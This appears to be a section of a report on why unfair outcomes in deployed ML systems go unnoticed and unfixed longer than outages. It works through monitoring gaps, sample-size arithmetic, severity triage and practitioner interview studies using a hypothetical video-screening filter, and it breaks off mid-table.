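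## Why outages raise alarms and unfair outcomes often do not

Engineers can't start work on a fairness issue until somebody notices it. Monitoring software usually detects an outage within minutes, but a service may treat one group worse than others for months before anyone finds out.

### How each problem reaches an engineer

Google gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a target that allows 250 of them to fail. If a faulty release makes half of all requests fail, about 870 fail every minute, and the day's allowance runs out in less than 20 seconds. The servers record whether each request succeeded, so nobody has to judge the results. The monitoring system compares the failure rate with the team's limit and pages the engineer on call, who typically has five minutes to respond.

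Suppose the screening model in the hypothetical video app wrongly holds back 10% of acceptable clips, and after a retraining this rises to 13% for one minority language. Every request still succeeds on time. The log records that the model held back a clip, but not that the decision was wrong. If the language supplies a tenth of the clips, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%. With 1,000 acceptable clips reviewed a day, chance alone typically moves the daily rate by about one percentage point, so the increase would not stand out from normal daily variation.

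| | Half of all requests fail | One group's error rate rises from 10% to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| What the team measures | Success or failure of every request | Errors in a reviewed sample, if someone splits it by group |
| Limit | A target set in advance | Often none |
| Who hears first | The engineer on call | Often a customer support agent or a journalist |
| How soon | Within minutes | About ten days with 100 reviewed clips a day from the group, or much later if nobody is checking |

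*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives a similar invented example of a lender whose credit model passes a fairness check at launch. Six months later, the gap between groups has grown past the limit that would have blocked the launch, but no alert goes off, because nobody measures the gap continuously.

To find a gap in outcomes between groups, a team has to know which people belong to which group, and usually which of the model's decisions were wrong. It also needs enough cases to compare and has to decide how large a gap matters. An engineer can detect an outage without most of this.

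### Missing demographic data

A video app's logs usually contain each user's language and country, but not race or religion. Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed could get demographic data only for whole regions or organisations, or not at all. In the United States, for example, federal privacy law and the policies of schools and districts typically prevent companies from collecting such data about individual pupils. One interviewee explained that figures for the whole school are a poor substitute, because a school may use the product only with its gifted pupils or only with those who need extra help.

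Some teams tried to guess the missing information. A data scientist working on automated hiring described a tool that estimated people's sex and ethnicity from their names and the locations of their internet addresses. The tool was "buggy", and the team decided not to use it. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes the gap between them look smaller. If a fifth of the people assigned to each of two groups really belong to the other, and the mistakes are otherwise random, a true gap of 3 percentage points will look like 1.8.

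The law can also make unfair outcomes harder to detect. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as some home loans. US regulators amended it in 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, and none lifts this ban. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if the lender didn't intend them. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for unequal results, which the ban already makes hard to measure.

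The European Union has moved towards allowing more measurement of bias. EU law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but the AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extends this permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the privacy association IAPP.

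The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), allows this only where it is "strictly necessary" and sets six conditions. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that wants to compare groups every week may find the deletion requirement awkward, because it will need similar data again for the next check. The amendment permits the newly covered companies to look for bias but does not require them to.

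Data protection rules and company policy may also hinder fairness work that nobody has forbidden. A legal team's ban on using sensitive attributes in a recommender can keep the model from directly treating people differently by race, but engineers need to know people's race to check whether it does so indirectly. They can't run that check if the company never collects the data.

### Late or missing ground truth

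To compare error rates across groups, engineers need to know the correct answers as well as which group each person belongs to. How soon they learn the correct answers depends on the task. In *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 guide to testing and monitoring ML systems at Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues point out that a model predicting ad clicks can be checked almost in real time, because the user either clicks or doesn't. For other tasks, the correct answer may be unknown long after the prediction, so they suggest having people label a sample of live cases.

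A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The video app has the same problem, because viewers can't react to a clip that the model held back. Only a human reviewer can establish that the clip was acceptable, and if the clip is in a minority language, the company has to find a reviewer who speaks it. One practitioner surveyed by Naveed and colleagues had trouble ensuring fairness across subgroups because they lacked "balanced ground truth data for all categories".

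Some fairness measures don't need ground truth. The app's team could compare the share of each group's clips that the model lets through, using only the logs and the clips' languages, and have an answer within hours. But one language may have more spam, so someone would still have to review a sample before deciding the gap was unjustified.

### How many labelled cases a check needs

Suppose the app's engineers have measured the 10% error rate in other languages so precisely that they can treat it as exact. They want to detect a rate of 13% in the minority language. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of labelled cases they need from that language is roughly:

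n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.03² ≈ 985

A labelled case here is an acceptable clip for which the engineers have both the reviewer's verdict and the model's decision. The measured error rate varies by chance from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87 / n). If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate falls more than 1.96 standard errors from 10% only about 5% of the time, so the engineers set the alarm there. For an 80% chance of triggering the alarm, the true rate must be a further 0.84 standard errors away. The gap of 0.03 between 10% and 13% must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula. A slightly more exact calculation gives about 840, so the engineers need somewhat under a thousand labelled cases.

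Collecting 985 labelled cases at 100 a day takes about ten days. If reviewers pick acceptable clips at random and a tenth of those clips are in the language, they have to review 1,000 clips a day to get 100 in that language.

| True error rate in the group | Labelled cases needed | Days at 100 cases a day | Days at 5 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 3,546 | 35 | 709 |
| 13% | 985 | 10 | 197 |
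| 16% | 293 | 3 | 59 |
| 23% | 82 | 1 | 16 |

*The error rate elsewhere is 10% in every row. The formula is only approximate, especially for small samples.*

A gap half as large takes almost four times as long to detect. For a small group with five labelled cases a day, a gap of 3 percentage points would take more than six months to detect, and by then the team might have retrained the model many times. Large gaps are much easier to find. A group with an error rate of 23% would stand out after about 80 cases, so if a team has a reasonable supply of labels and still misses such a gap for months, it probably hasn't looked for it.

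Fairness alerts are harder to set up when there are many groups to check. Recommender engineers told Yan and colleagues that they had "thousands of groups to consider", with too little data on most of them. One said that most fairness measures are designed for only a few groups. Dividing users by 20 languages, 20 regions and five age bands produces 2,000 groups. If a team tested each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would get about 100 false alarms per round even if the system treated every group equally. On-call engineers already ignore or silence alerts that are usually false, and they would probably do the same with these.

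The team could make the test stricter by replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 4.2, which keeps the risk of any false alarm across all 2,000 groups at about 5%. Each group would then need about 3,200 labelled cases, or 6.4 million in total. It would be more realistic to test a few dozen groups and accept that gaps in the others will go unnoticed. Someone would then have to choose the groups, and one technical director told Holstein and colleagues that the right ones depend on the product. For software that grades essays, for instance, it may matter most whether the writer is a native speaker.

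Very small groups can also produce misleading results. Narla tested a standard method for reducing gaps between groups on data from several fields. Some of the method's apparent failures disappeared once the comparison excluded groups below a minimum size.

### No agreed limit

Even a precise measurement can't trigger an alert until someone has chosen a limit. Narla describes two conventions that researchers often use. The first allows a difference of up to 0.1 between groups in the share of people who get a favourable result. The second, which comes from US guidelines on employment discrimination, requires the lower share to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. Neither is a general legal standard for ML systems.

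The two tests can give opposite results. If a model recommends 10% of one group's clips and 5% of another's, the difference of 0.05 passes the first test, but the ratio of 0.5 fails the second. If it recommends 96% and 85%, the difference of 0.11 fails and the ratio of 0.89 passes. A team therefore has to decide which measure suits its product before it can debate the limit. The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed typically wrote more than five new fairness measures per project, so even two systems at the same company might not share a limit.

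A team may argue about whether it needs 99.9% or 99.99% uptime, but its members will at least agree that fewer failed requests are better. With fairness, closing one gap can widen another.

Some harms are hard to express as a number. One team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed found that its image captioning system often described female doctors as nurses, which it discovered because it had designed its test images with such problems in mind. Other teams searched the research literature for fairness measures and often found none that fitted their product, partly because much of the research concerned who gets a loan or a job rather than how a system portrays people.

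Few teams in 2019 had set a fairness limit that would trigger an alarm when crossed. The survey put its questions about fairness metrics and automated fairness tests to only about a quarter of its respondents. Of these, 23% said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had such metrics, and 20% said the same about running such tests.

### What teams choose to monitor

Breck and colleagues' guide contains 28 tests for judging whether an ML system is ready for live use. Seven concern monitoring after release. They cover changes in the systems that supply data, invalid inputs, differences between training data and live data, the model's age, numerical errors, computing performance and prediction quality. None of the seven is specifically for fairness. Fairness is instead covered by the tests of the model itself, where Breck and colleagues recommend comparing predictions for different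 groups of users.

A team could use the last monitoring test to cover part of the gap. The guide suggests checking whether predictions are too high or too low on average within a "slice" of the data, but the team would have to choose demographic groups as the slices. Although the guide is nine years old and companies can now buy automated fairness monitors, it shows what experienced engineers thought a live system needed at the time.

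Breck and colleagues also used the tests in interviews with 36 teams at Google. One team, which worked with speech recordings, was confident that its system couldn't be biased because it processed only sound waves, represented as lists of numbers. The interviewers asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After a long pause, the team agreed it hadn't considered this and said it would look into it. No alert would have prompted that check, because nobody had thought to measure how well the system worked for these speakers.

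In the more recent survey by Naveed and colleagues, fairness violations made up 8% of the problems that respondents described in live systems, compared with 11% for security and privacy and far more for the quality of the model's output. The question was open-ended and went to the roughly 64 people who had encountered problems. If each had described one problem, about five would have mentioned unfairness. The 8% is a poor guide to how often systems are unfair, because people can report only what they have noticed, and an engineer who never measures results by group is unlikely to notice unfairness.

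Fairness also received 8% when Naveed and colleagues asked what practitioners prioritise in monitoring. Model performance came first (12%), followed by response time (11%) and safety (9%). These are shares of all the options selected, not of people, so if each person had ticked six options, an 8% share would mean that almost half of them had chosen fairness. Naveed and colleagues don't report how many options people ticked, so we can't tell how many chose fairness.

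Availability received only 6%, less than fairness, so the survey doesn't show that practitioners consider fairness less worth monitoring than uptime. This seems to conflict with the recommender engineers who put uptime first, but answering a question about monitoring priorities is different from choosing between two jobs on a busy day. Some respondents may also have taken availability for granted because their cloud provider already monitors it.

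Only a small portion of the respondents reported monitoring fairness, and Naveed and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may be one reason. The tools may also be a factor. The survey lists Pingdom and Amazon CloudWatch for uptime, and both check a service around the clock. The fairness tools it lists are Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two free toolkits that, as Narla points out, evaluate a model at a single point in time. An engineer has to remember to run them again and read the results.

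The people who want fairness monitoring may not be the ones who receive alerts. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who built or needed monitoring tools about what such tools should do. All 13 talked about the model's performance and changes in its data, and five talked about fairness. Interviewees described fairness monitoring as "good to have" and driven by regulation, mostly at large banks, where compliance and risk managers asked for it. But the interviewees' customers wanted to know immediately when a data pipeline broke down. The sample is small and averaged under three years' experience in the field, but the contrast matches what the recommender engineers said about emergencies.

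### Complaints and press coverage

Without an alert, a team depends on someone outside it to notice the problem. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their teams learned of serious fairness issues from customers' complaints or, worse, from the news. One engineer expected to find out "if someone raises hell online". The same teams looked for security weaknesses before anyone complained.

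Testing with users before release often misses serious issues, according to 51% of the survey's respondents. One reason is that the tests are small. A chatbot researcher said their team got eight or ten participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten people has a 60% chance of including nobody from it.

Of the respondents whose team had never found a fairness issue, 80% suspected they might have missed some, and 55% thought that undetected issues "probably" or "definitely" existed.

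Complaints are a poor substitute for alerts because each user sees only their own results. A creator whose clip disappears can't tell whether the model makes more mistakes in one language than in another, and may blame bad luck or not realise anything went wrong. A group that finds a product unusable may leave without complaining. The complaints that do arrive probably come from people who understand what happened and have time to report it.

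The team then has to work out whether a complaint is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. Holstein and colleagues found that this was difficult, and 62% of the respondents who answered the question said a tool for finding more examples of the same problem would be at least "very" useful. The team may also have to persuade colleagues that the problem is real, which an engineer reporting an outage rarely has to do. A manager of a translation product said that a hundred examples would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept the problem and solve it.

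Public complaints can reveal unfair outcomes when the pattern is easy to see. Many customers of one image captioning system noticed that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified famous people from others. Recommenders are harder to judge from outside, since every user gets different results. After release, their engineers look through users' feedback and behaviour for what two of them called "hidden" biases. Yan and colleagues describe this work as slow and largely manual.

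### Accuracy can fail silently too

A system can get worse in ways other than fairness without setting off an alert. The recommender that was missing half the values of a feature still answered every request. When the ground truth arrives late, both a drop in accuracy for all users and a gap between groups can go unnoticed.

Breck and colleagues found many weaknesses in monitoring at Google. One team couldn't tell whether its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country, and relied heavily on its own members' experience with the product. Several other teams didn't monitor their models because they expected the engineers of a larger system to notice any problem, but a small model's errors can be hidden by the larger system's normal variation. Differences between training data and live data had caused faults for many teams, yet the test for such differences was among the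 least used. Naveed and colleagues found that 23% of the practitioners they surveyed didn't monitor their live ML systems at all.

Some unfair outcomes do raise an alarm. If an update makes the app crash for everyone who uses a language that accounts for 1% of requests, the failure rate reaches 1%. That is 100 times what a 99.99% target allows, and the engineer on call will get an alert within minutes. The servers can detect this fault because a crashed request is visibly a failure. They can't detect a wrong prediction without knowing the right answer, whether it affects one group or everyone.

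A general loss of accuracy often shows up quickly in figures the company already tracks, such as clicks or sales. If recommendations get worse for all users, clicks may fall within a day and a product manager will ask why. If they get worse by the same amount for only a tenth of users, clicks fall about a tenth as much, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary slow day. Some unfair recommendations may not reduce clicks at all. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to less biased ones, even when they knew about the bias.

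## How teams decide which problems to fix first

Engineers can't handle every problem they learn about, so they triage, handling some now and others later or never. They can fix a problem at once, apply a quick patch to limit the damage, discuss it, postpone the work or drop it. To choose, they need at least a rough idea of how many people the problem affects, how badly, and how much work a fix would take. Monitoring software supplies most of this information for an outage, but for a fairness issue engineers may have only a few complaints or a comment from the fairness team.

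### Severity levels

Many companies make part of the decision in advance by sorting problems into severity levels, each with its own deadline or response. GitLab, whose website lets programmers store code and work on it together, publishes its levels in a staff handbook. GitLab's *Issue Triage* gives these limits for faults that affect the site's availability:

| Severity | Effect on users | Limit the damage within | Fix fully within |
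|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks the work of 20% or more, with no workaround | 8 hours | 48 hours |
| 2 | Blocks 5–20% with no workaround, or 20% or more with a reasonable one | 24 hours | 7 days |
| 3 | Minor inconvenience, up to 5% of users | 72 hours | 30 days |
| 4 | Minimal effect, under 5% of users | 7 days | 60 days |

Each problem also gets a priority from 1 to 4, which guides when someone will work on it. Priority 1 means as soon as possible, whatever else the team has to do, and priority 4 has no timeline. GitLab doesn't let staff assign priority 4 to an availability fault, so even the mildest one has a timeline.

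Other companies use similar scales. PagerDuty, which sells software for managing alerts, defines five levels in its *Severity Levels*. The top two cover critical failures that affect many customers, and the lowest covers cosmetic bugs, which get only a ticket. PagerDuty advises other companies to make their own definitions very specific, usually by stating the percentage of users affected. Atlassian, another software company, alerts on-call staff at any hour for its top two levels and handles the third during working hours.

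Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers facing a major outage to restore the service before following their instinct to look for the cause. They might do this by sending traffic elsewhere or switching off part of the system.

### Where a fairness issue would fall

Neither GitLab's table of bug types nor PagerDuty's scale has an entry for unfairness, so an engineer would have to fit a fairness issue into some other category. The filter in the hypothetical video app wrongly holds back 23% of acceptable clips in a minority language and 3% in the main one. If the creators who post in the minority language make up 2% of users, the number of people affected would make this severity 3 at most on GitLab's availability scale.

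The engineer might instead call it a general bug, which GitLab ranks by how badly a feature is broken. If creators can't appeal the filter's decisions, the problem could count as a broken feature with no workaround, which is severity 1 and has a 30-day deadline. If they can appeal, it would probably be severity 3, with about 90 days. An engineer who thought it only an inconvenience would choose severity 4 and allow more than 120 days. The deadline depends heavily on how the engineer describes the problem.

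A scale based on percentages also limits how urgent a small group's problem can be rated. If a fault shut out a group that made up 4% of GitLab's users, the percentages alone would put the fault at severity 3, alongside minor inconveniences.

Some companies already give certain kinds of harm top priority without requiring a minimum number of victims. Atlassian treats a breach of privacy as a top-level incident, and GitLab does the same for any data loss that directly affects customers. A company could add a similar rule for unfair outcomes, such as declaring a top-level incident when the error rate for one group is more than three times the rate for everyone else.

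Some existing rules might help even without that change. GitLab and PagerDuty tell staff who can't decide between two severity levels to choose the higher one. PagerDuty also lets any employee treat an event as severity 2 if they think it needs an incident response. An engineer could use that rule for a fairness issue, but would have to be willing to interrupt colleagues over a gap that might turn out to be justified.

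### Small changes now, large ones after a discussion

The recommender engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed had no comparable table for fairness. Most could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's comments, and they sometimes considered how much work a change would take. P1 said that if the fairness team wanted them to remove one feature, "normally we will simply do it", but a change that needed a lot of work would probably require "another broader discussion".

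Discussing an expensive change to a system that serves a billion people may be sensible, since the change could affect many other teams. But P1 didn't mention a deadline for the discussion, and an issue could wait while engineers dealt with easier ones. Yan and colleagues concluded that practitioners were solving easy issues and neglecting others that might be more serious. The researchers didn't follow any issue to see how the discussion ended, and nobody else appears to have tracked fairness issues through a company's triage either.

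Some of the fairness team's comments were also hard to act on. P1 agreed with some but couldn't solve the problems they raised, and P2 received comments on outdated designs. Engineers found the legal team much easier to deal with. P2 said that when the legal team objected to something, it was "a clear 'no'" and the engineers knew the reasons. Engineers described weighing the fairness team's comments against the work involved, but didn't describe doing this with the legal team's objections.

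Fairness issues also competed with one another. One participant had to check that a system treated job seekers in one region equally and that advertisers in several regions followed different sets of fairness rules. The same person had to find time for both goals, although they didn't conflict. P1 said that engineers lacked a convincing standard procedure for handling trade-offs between groups of users.

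### Choosing which groups to test

Teams also decide which groups to test for unfair results. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied this choice with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They first interviewed a manager or other member of each team. Seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart, to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Six of the seven worked on language technology, such as chatbots and text prediction.

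Every team named far more groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked them to set priorities. Participants discussed that step more than any other part of the workshops and reached little agreement.

Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harm. Many teams had no regular way to hear from the people their product might harm, so they had to guess how severe each harm was. One applied scientist suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the affected group. With that method, a mild problem for a large group can outrank a serious problem for a small one, and a participant on another team wondered how to balance the two.

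Three of the seven teams discussed starting with groups whose results they could improve quickly. One participant gave British English as an example, although Madaio and colleagues point out that its speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results. Some teams also favoured groups they already had data on.

Bad publicity was another consideration. A participant on the same team thought poor results for speakers of African American English would be more harmful, and more likely to attract attention online, than poor results for speakers of British English. Here, concern about publicity favoured the group the participant thought was at greater risk, but it would do less for people who don't use social media or can't get others to notice their complaints.

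Finally, teams considered which customers and markets mattered most to the business. Participants on almost every team said their company ranked markets by commercial importance and released products in the top ones first. One manager worried that speakers of a low-ranked language might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

A fraud detection team had to choose between a strict model and a more lenient one that would flag fewer clients. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view" and chose the lenient model, as the money-transfer companies that used the system wanted. This may have suited the people whose payments the strict model would have wrongly flagged, but they had no part in the discussion.

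Several teams needed evidence of unfair results to persuade their leaders to pay for an evaluation, but they needed the evaluation to get that evidence. At triage, a team in this position cannot say how large the harm is, while colleagues who want to speed up the service can usually say how slow it is.

The workshops were about which groups to test, not which faults to repair in a live system, and a researcher was there to keep the discussion going. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most of their coworkers. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, but none had discussed it by the time they returned.

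### Accepting a good-enough result

Specialists in fairness have to compromise too. For the doctoral dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness or recommender systems for an hour each, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. Smith found them through personal contacts and recommendations, and asked mainly how they tested systems for fairness, not how they repaired them. The study also appeared as a conference paper, *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025). Michael Madaio worked on both this study and the workshops, so the two are not fully independent.

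Smith describes three constraints on fairness testing in companies. Testers have to fit in with product teams that have other goals and deadlines. They often lack access to the data and users they need, or the authority to choose what to test. They also need support from senior managers, which is easier to get for simple measures that don't threaten revenue. One expert recalled product teams with no time that quarter suggesting another try in three to six months, which the expert considered "totally reasonable".

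Under these constraints, practitioners do what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing: they accept a good enough result instead of searching for the best one. One participant's team had a list of 12 or 15 personal characteristics that could affect how well a product works for someone. With unlimited time, they might have tested every new feature for all of them, but they had to choose. Another expert started with known harms because nobody had time to list everything that could go wrong. Some relied on complaints from social media or customer service, although Smith notes that people then have to suffer a harm before anyone looks for it.

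To satisfice, a team needs to know what counts as good enough. Several experts used a business target to decide this. One would make a model as fair as possible, as long as its performance didn't fall by more than a set amount.

Smith suggests that limiting unfairness first might be ideal, but says that companies usually put business goals first. The order can change which fix a team chooses. Suppose a team can make one of three changes to its recommender. The first lowers users' activity by 0.1% and leaves a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups, the second lowers it by 0.4% and leaves a gap of 8 points, and the third lowers it by 1% and leaves a gap of 2. If managers allow a loss of up to 0.5%, the team will choose the second change, which leaves the smallest gap within that limit. If they instead required a gap of no more than 5 points and then asked for as much activity as possible,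 the team would have to choose the third.

Smith defends satisficing because imperfect work is better than none, and a team can improve on it later. One participant made the same point, saying that "not everything's set in stone". But someone has to find time for those improvements, and the team is unlikely to put them first in its next round of triage if managers have already accepted the result as good enough.

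### Scoring harm against repair time

Some of these judgements can be turned into a calculation. Suppose one engineer has two problems to fix, and the team can measure the harm from each in the same invented units. A latency fault, which makes the service slow, costs 100 units a day and takes one day to fix. A fairness issue costs 20 units a day and takes 15 days. Dividing the daily harm by the repair time gives each problem a score:

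| Problem | Harm per day | Days to fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency fault | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Fairness issue | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

The engineer should fix the latency fault first, because the total loss is then 420 units rather than 1,900. In that order, the latency fault adds 100 units during the one day it takes to fix, and the fairness issue adds 20 units a day for 16 days, or 320. In the opposite order, the fairness issue adds 300 units during the 15 days it takes to fix, and the latency fault adds 100 units a day for 16 days, or 1,600.

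The same rule works for any two problems. Suppose problems A and B cause daily harms *a* and *b* and take *s* and *t* days to fix. Fixing A first delays B by *s* days, which adds *bs* of harm, while fixing B first delays A by *t* days, which adds *at*. Fixing A first is therefore better whenever *bs* is less than *at*, or equivalently, whenever *a*/*s* is greater than *b*/*t*.

Now suppose a new latency fault of the same size appears every morning. The engineer spends every day fixing it and never starts on the fairness issue, which causes a loss of 1,800 units over 90 days. Switching would still be a mistake. After 15 days on the fairness issue, 15 latency faults would be waiting, and with a new one arriving each day, the engineer could never reduce that backlog. The backlog would cause an extra loss of 1,500 units a day, while fixing the fairness issue would save 20.

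The order of work is therefore right, but the team may have too few people. A second engineer could fix the fairness issue in 15 days, so it would cause 300 units of harm instead of 1,800. Whether this justifies 15 days of an engineer's time depends on how much the company would pay to prevent 1,500 units of harm, and on what else that engineer could do. Triage is no help with this decision because it is only a way to allocate the engineers a team already has. The team could also look for the cause of the recurring latency faults. If the faults occurred only every other day, the first engineer could finish the fairness issue in 30 days.

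The result also depends on the estimate of 20 units a day, which is likely to be too low if nobody has measured the harm. If the team based it on complaints, and only a third of the harm led to a complaint, the real figure would be 60 units a day and the score would be 4. That is still far below the latency fault's score, which the fairness issue would match only if it caused 1,500 units of harm a day.

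But the error could matter a lot when the team compares the fairness issue with ordinary model improvements. An improvement worth 5 units a day that takes two days scores 2.5, so the team would do it before a fairness issue that scored 1.3 but after one that scored 4. Measuring the harm properly may therefore do little to move fairness work ahead of outages, but could move it ahead of other planned work.

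The score also assumes that the harm stays the same each day. A recommender learns from how people respond to its own recommendations, which can widen a gap between groups. If the harm started at 20 units a day and grew by 2% daily, it would total about 4,900 units after 90 days instead of 1,800.

A quick patch can move a fairness issue up the priority list. In the video app, engineers might send some of the clips that the filter would hold back to human reviewers. If this took a day to set up and halved the harm, it would score 10, more than seven times the score of the full repair. GitLab recommends a similar approach to slow pages, in which the team improves what it can and then reassesses the severity. The drawback is that the team would then be even less likely to get to the full repair. Only 10 units of harm a day would remain, so if the repair still took 15 days, its score would fall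 to 0.7.

### Whether outages should come first

There are good reasons to fix an outage first. While a service is down, nobody can use it, including the people it normally treats unfairly. A fairer upload filter, for example, doesn't help creators who can't upload anything. An outage may even hurt disadvantaged people most if they have no other service to turn to. Engineers can often end an outage quickly by restoring an earlier version, so fairness work need not wait long. They also know that an outage is a problem, while a gap between groups may be due to chance or have an acceptable explanation.

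These reasons are much weaker for a minor slowdown. Engineers who put "uptime" first may be dealing with either a total failure or a service slightly below a demanding target, and the total failure deserves higher priority.

Adding up the harm to everyone can also make a serious problem for a few people look small. Suppose creators try to upload 10,000 acceptable clips a day to the video app, 1,000 of them in the minority language. A one-hour outage loses about 417 clips if creators don't try again later. The filter wrongly holds back 230 minority-language clips a day, 200 more than it would at the main language's error rate.

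| | One-hour outage | Filter's extra errors in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Main-language clips lost | 375 | 0 |
| Minority-language clips lost | 42 | 200 |
| Total | 417 | 200 |
| Share of the minority language's clips | 4% | 20% |

The outage does twice as much damage in total, but the filter does almost five times as much damage to creators in the minority language, and it repeats that damage every day. Losing an extra 20% of their clips is like being unable to upload for 4.8 hours a day, while a 99.99% uptime target allows less than five minutes of downtime a month.

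A team could instead rank problems by how much they harm the worst-affected group. A total outage would still come first, because every group would be losing all its clips. The filter would come ahead of a minor slowdown. But error rates for very small groups are unreliable, and a team that looked only at the worst-affected group might spend months helping a handful of people while thousands of others had a slightly milder problem.

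Teams can compromise by keeping the total but giving more weight to harm that falls on a disadvantaged group. If each minority-language clip counted three times, the filter's errors would score 600 and the outage 500, so the filter would come first. If each counted twice, the outage would still come first. Someone therefore has to choose the weight and defend it to colleagues, a decision that is as much moral as technical.

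Madaio and colleagues doubt that teams can put such different harms on one scale. Their objection is reasonable, since a lost clip and an insulting caption have no obvious common unit. But a team that refuses to score problems still has to choose between them, and people in Madaio and colleagues' workshops often prioritized problems that were easy to fix or might cause bad publicity. If a team scores problems explicitly, colleagues can at least dispute the scores.

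Under any scoring method, a low-scoring problem can be put off indefinitely, because something more urgent can come up every day. GitLab partly addresses this by requiring staff to account for open bugs. If they plan to fix a bug, they must post an update every six months and, once it is overdue, explain why it is still open. If they don't plan to fix it, they must give a reason. The same requirement would force a team to admit that it had decided not to fix a fairness issue, though the team could repeat the same reason every six months.

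## What it takes to repair unfairness in a live system

When a faulty release takes a service down, engineers can often restore it by going back to the previous version, even if they don't know what was wrong with the new one. This seldom works for unfairness, because every version the team has kept may treat the same group badly. In that case, engineers have to find the cause and build something better.

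### When restoring the previous version works

Restoring the previous version works when a recent release caused the problem. Suppose the hypothetical video app retrains its screening model, and the share of acceptable clips in one minority language that it holds back rises from 10% to 13%. Engineers can check whether the new version caused the increase by running both versions on the same 1,000 acceptable clips in that language. Say both versions hold back 90 of the clips, the new version alone holds back another 40, and the old version alone holds back another 10. If the versions were equally good, the 50 clips held back by only one version would split about 25 to 25, give or take three or four, so a split of 40 to 10 is strong evidence that the new version is worse.

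Going back to an older version of the model only works for a short time in a system that has to keep up with new content, and it also undoes whatever the release improved. If the fault came from recent data, the next automatic retraining may reintroduce the fault within hours. The engineers then have to stop the retraining or remove the data.

Restoring an old version doesn't fix a filter that has always held back 23% of acceptable clips in one language and 3% in another, and repairing that disparity takes much longer than a rollback.

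### From a complaint to a set of measures

The repair might start when a creator complains that clips keep disappearing. Engineers first have to find out whether this is a pattern, so they ask reviewers who speak the language to judge a sample. A sample of fewer than a hundred clips would be enough to reveal a gap this wide.

The team then needs to measure progress. It has to track both the error rate on acceptable clips and the number of unfit clips that get through in each language, because switching off the filter would reduce the first to zero while letting every unfit clip through. It may also want to know how long creators wait for an appeal and whether clips released late get fewer views.

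Real projects accumulate measures in a similar way. The recommender engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed began with measures from earlier projects and their own intuition, then added others as users' reactions exposed problems they had missed. As a result, a typical project came to need more than five new measures. P9 said that even when relevant research existed, the team had to "come up with a clear formula and implement it by ourselves".

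Half of the engineers had trouble reusing their company's earlier fairness measures. P7 could find the old code and comments but couldn't tell whether the code would suit a new project without documents explaining the context. P3 liked the idea of documenting fairness work but didn't know how much detail to include. Companies have standard procedures for recording and approving code changes, but Yan and colleagues found little comparable support for fairness work. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports that such documentation has since become more standard, although practices still differ between teams and records quickly go out of date as models change.

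### Finding the cause

The filter might make more mistakes in the minority language because it learned from too few clips in that language, or because reviewers mislabelled those clips. An earlier step might also be at fault, such as speech recognition that gives the filter garbled transcripts. Engineers can test for bad transcripts by having people type correct ones for some of the clips that the filter wrongly held back. If the filter then passes most of those clips, the team should repair the speech recognition, and collecting more training clips would probably waste time.

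Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed struggled to isolate causes like this, and some had spent a lot of time and money on dead ends. They also disagreed about where to start. A developer of one image captioning system considered collecting more data a last resort because of the cost, while a product manager for another considered it the default. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, 73% had collected more training data, the most common approach.

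Teams mostly relied on developers' intuition to decide how much data to collect. The same product manager called this "hope and trial and error". A developer on that team said first estimates were often wrong and it could take two weeks to get an answer, so a team that guessed too low twice could lose about a month before its third attempt. The interviews took place before 2019, and AI agents that run model experiments may now shorten the wait, but they can't supply examples that nobody has collected.

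The missing examples may be hard to find even when a team knows what it needs. A developer on the team whose image captioning system misidentified celebrities from some countries pointed out that nobody knew what all those people looked like. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in the company's data. If only 5% of the available essays scored highly, people would have to mark about 4,000 to find 200.

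### Choosing a remedy

The quickest change may be to raise the filter's cut-off for the minority language. Suppose the model gives each clip a risk score, and the filter holds back every clip that scores above the cut-off. In this invented example, the language has 1,000 acceptable clips and 200 unfit ones a day.

| Cut-off for the minority language | Acceptable clips wrongly held back | Unfit clips let through |
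|---|---|---|
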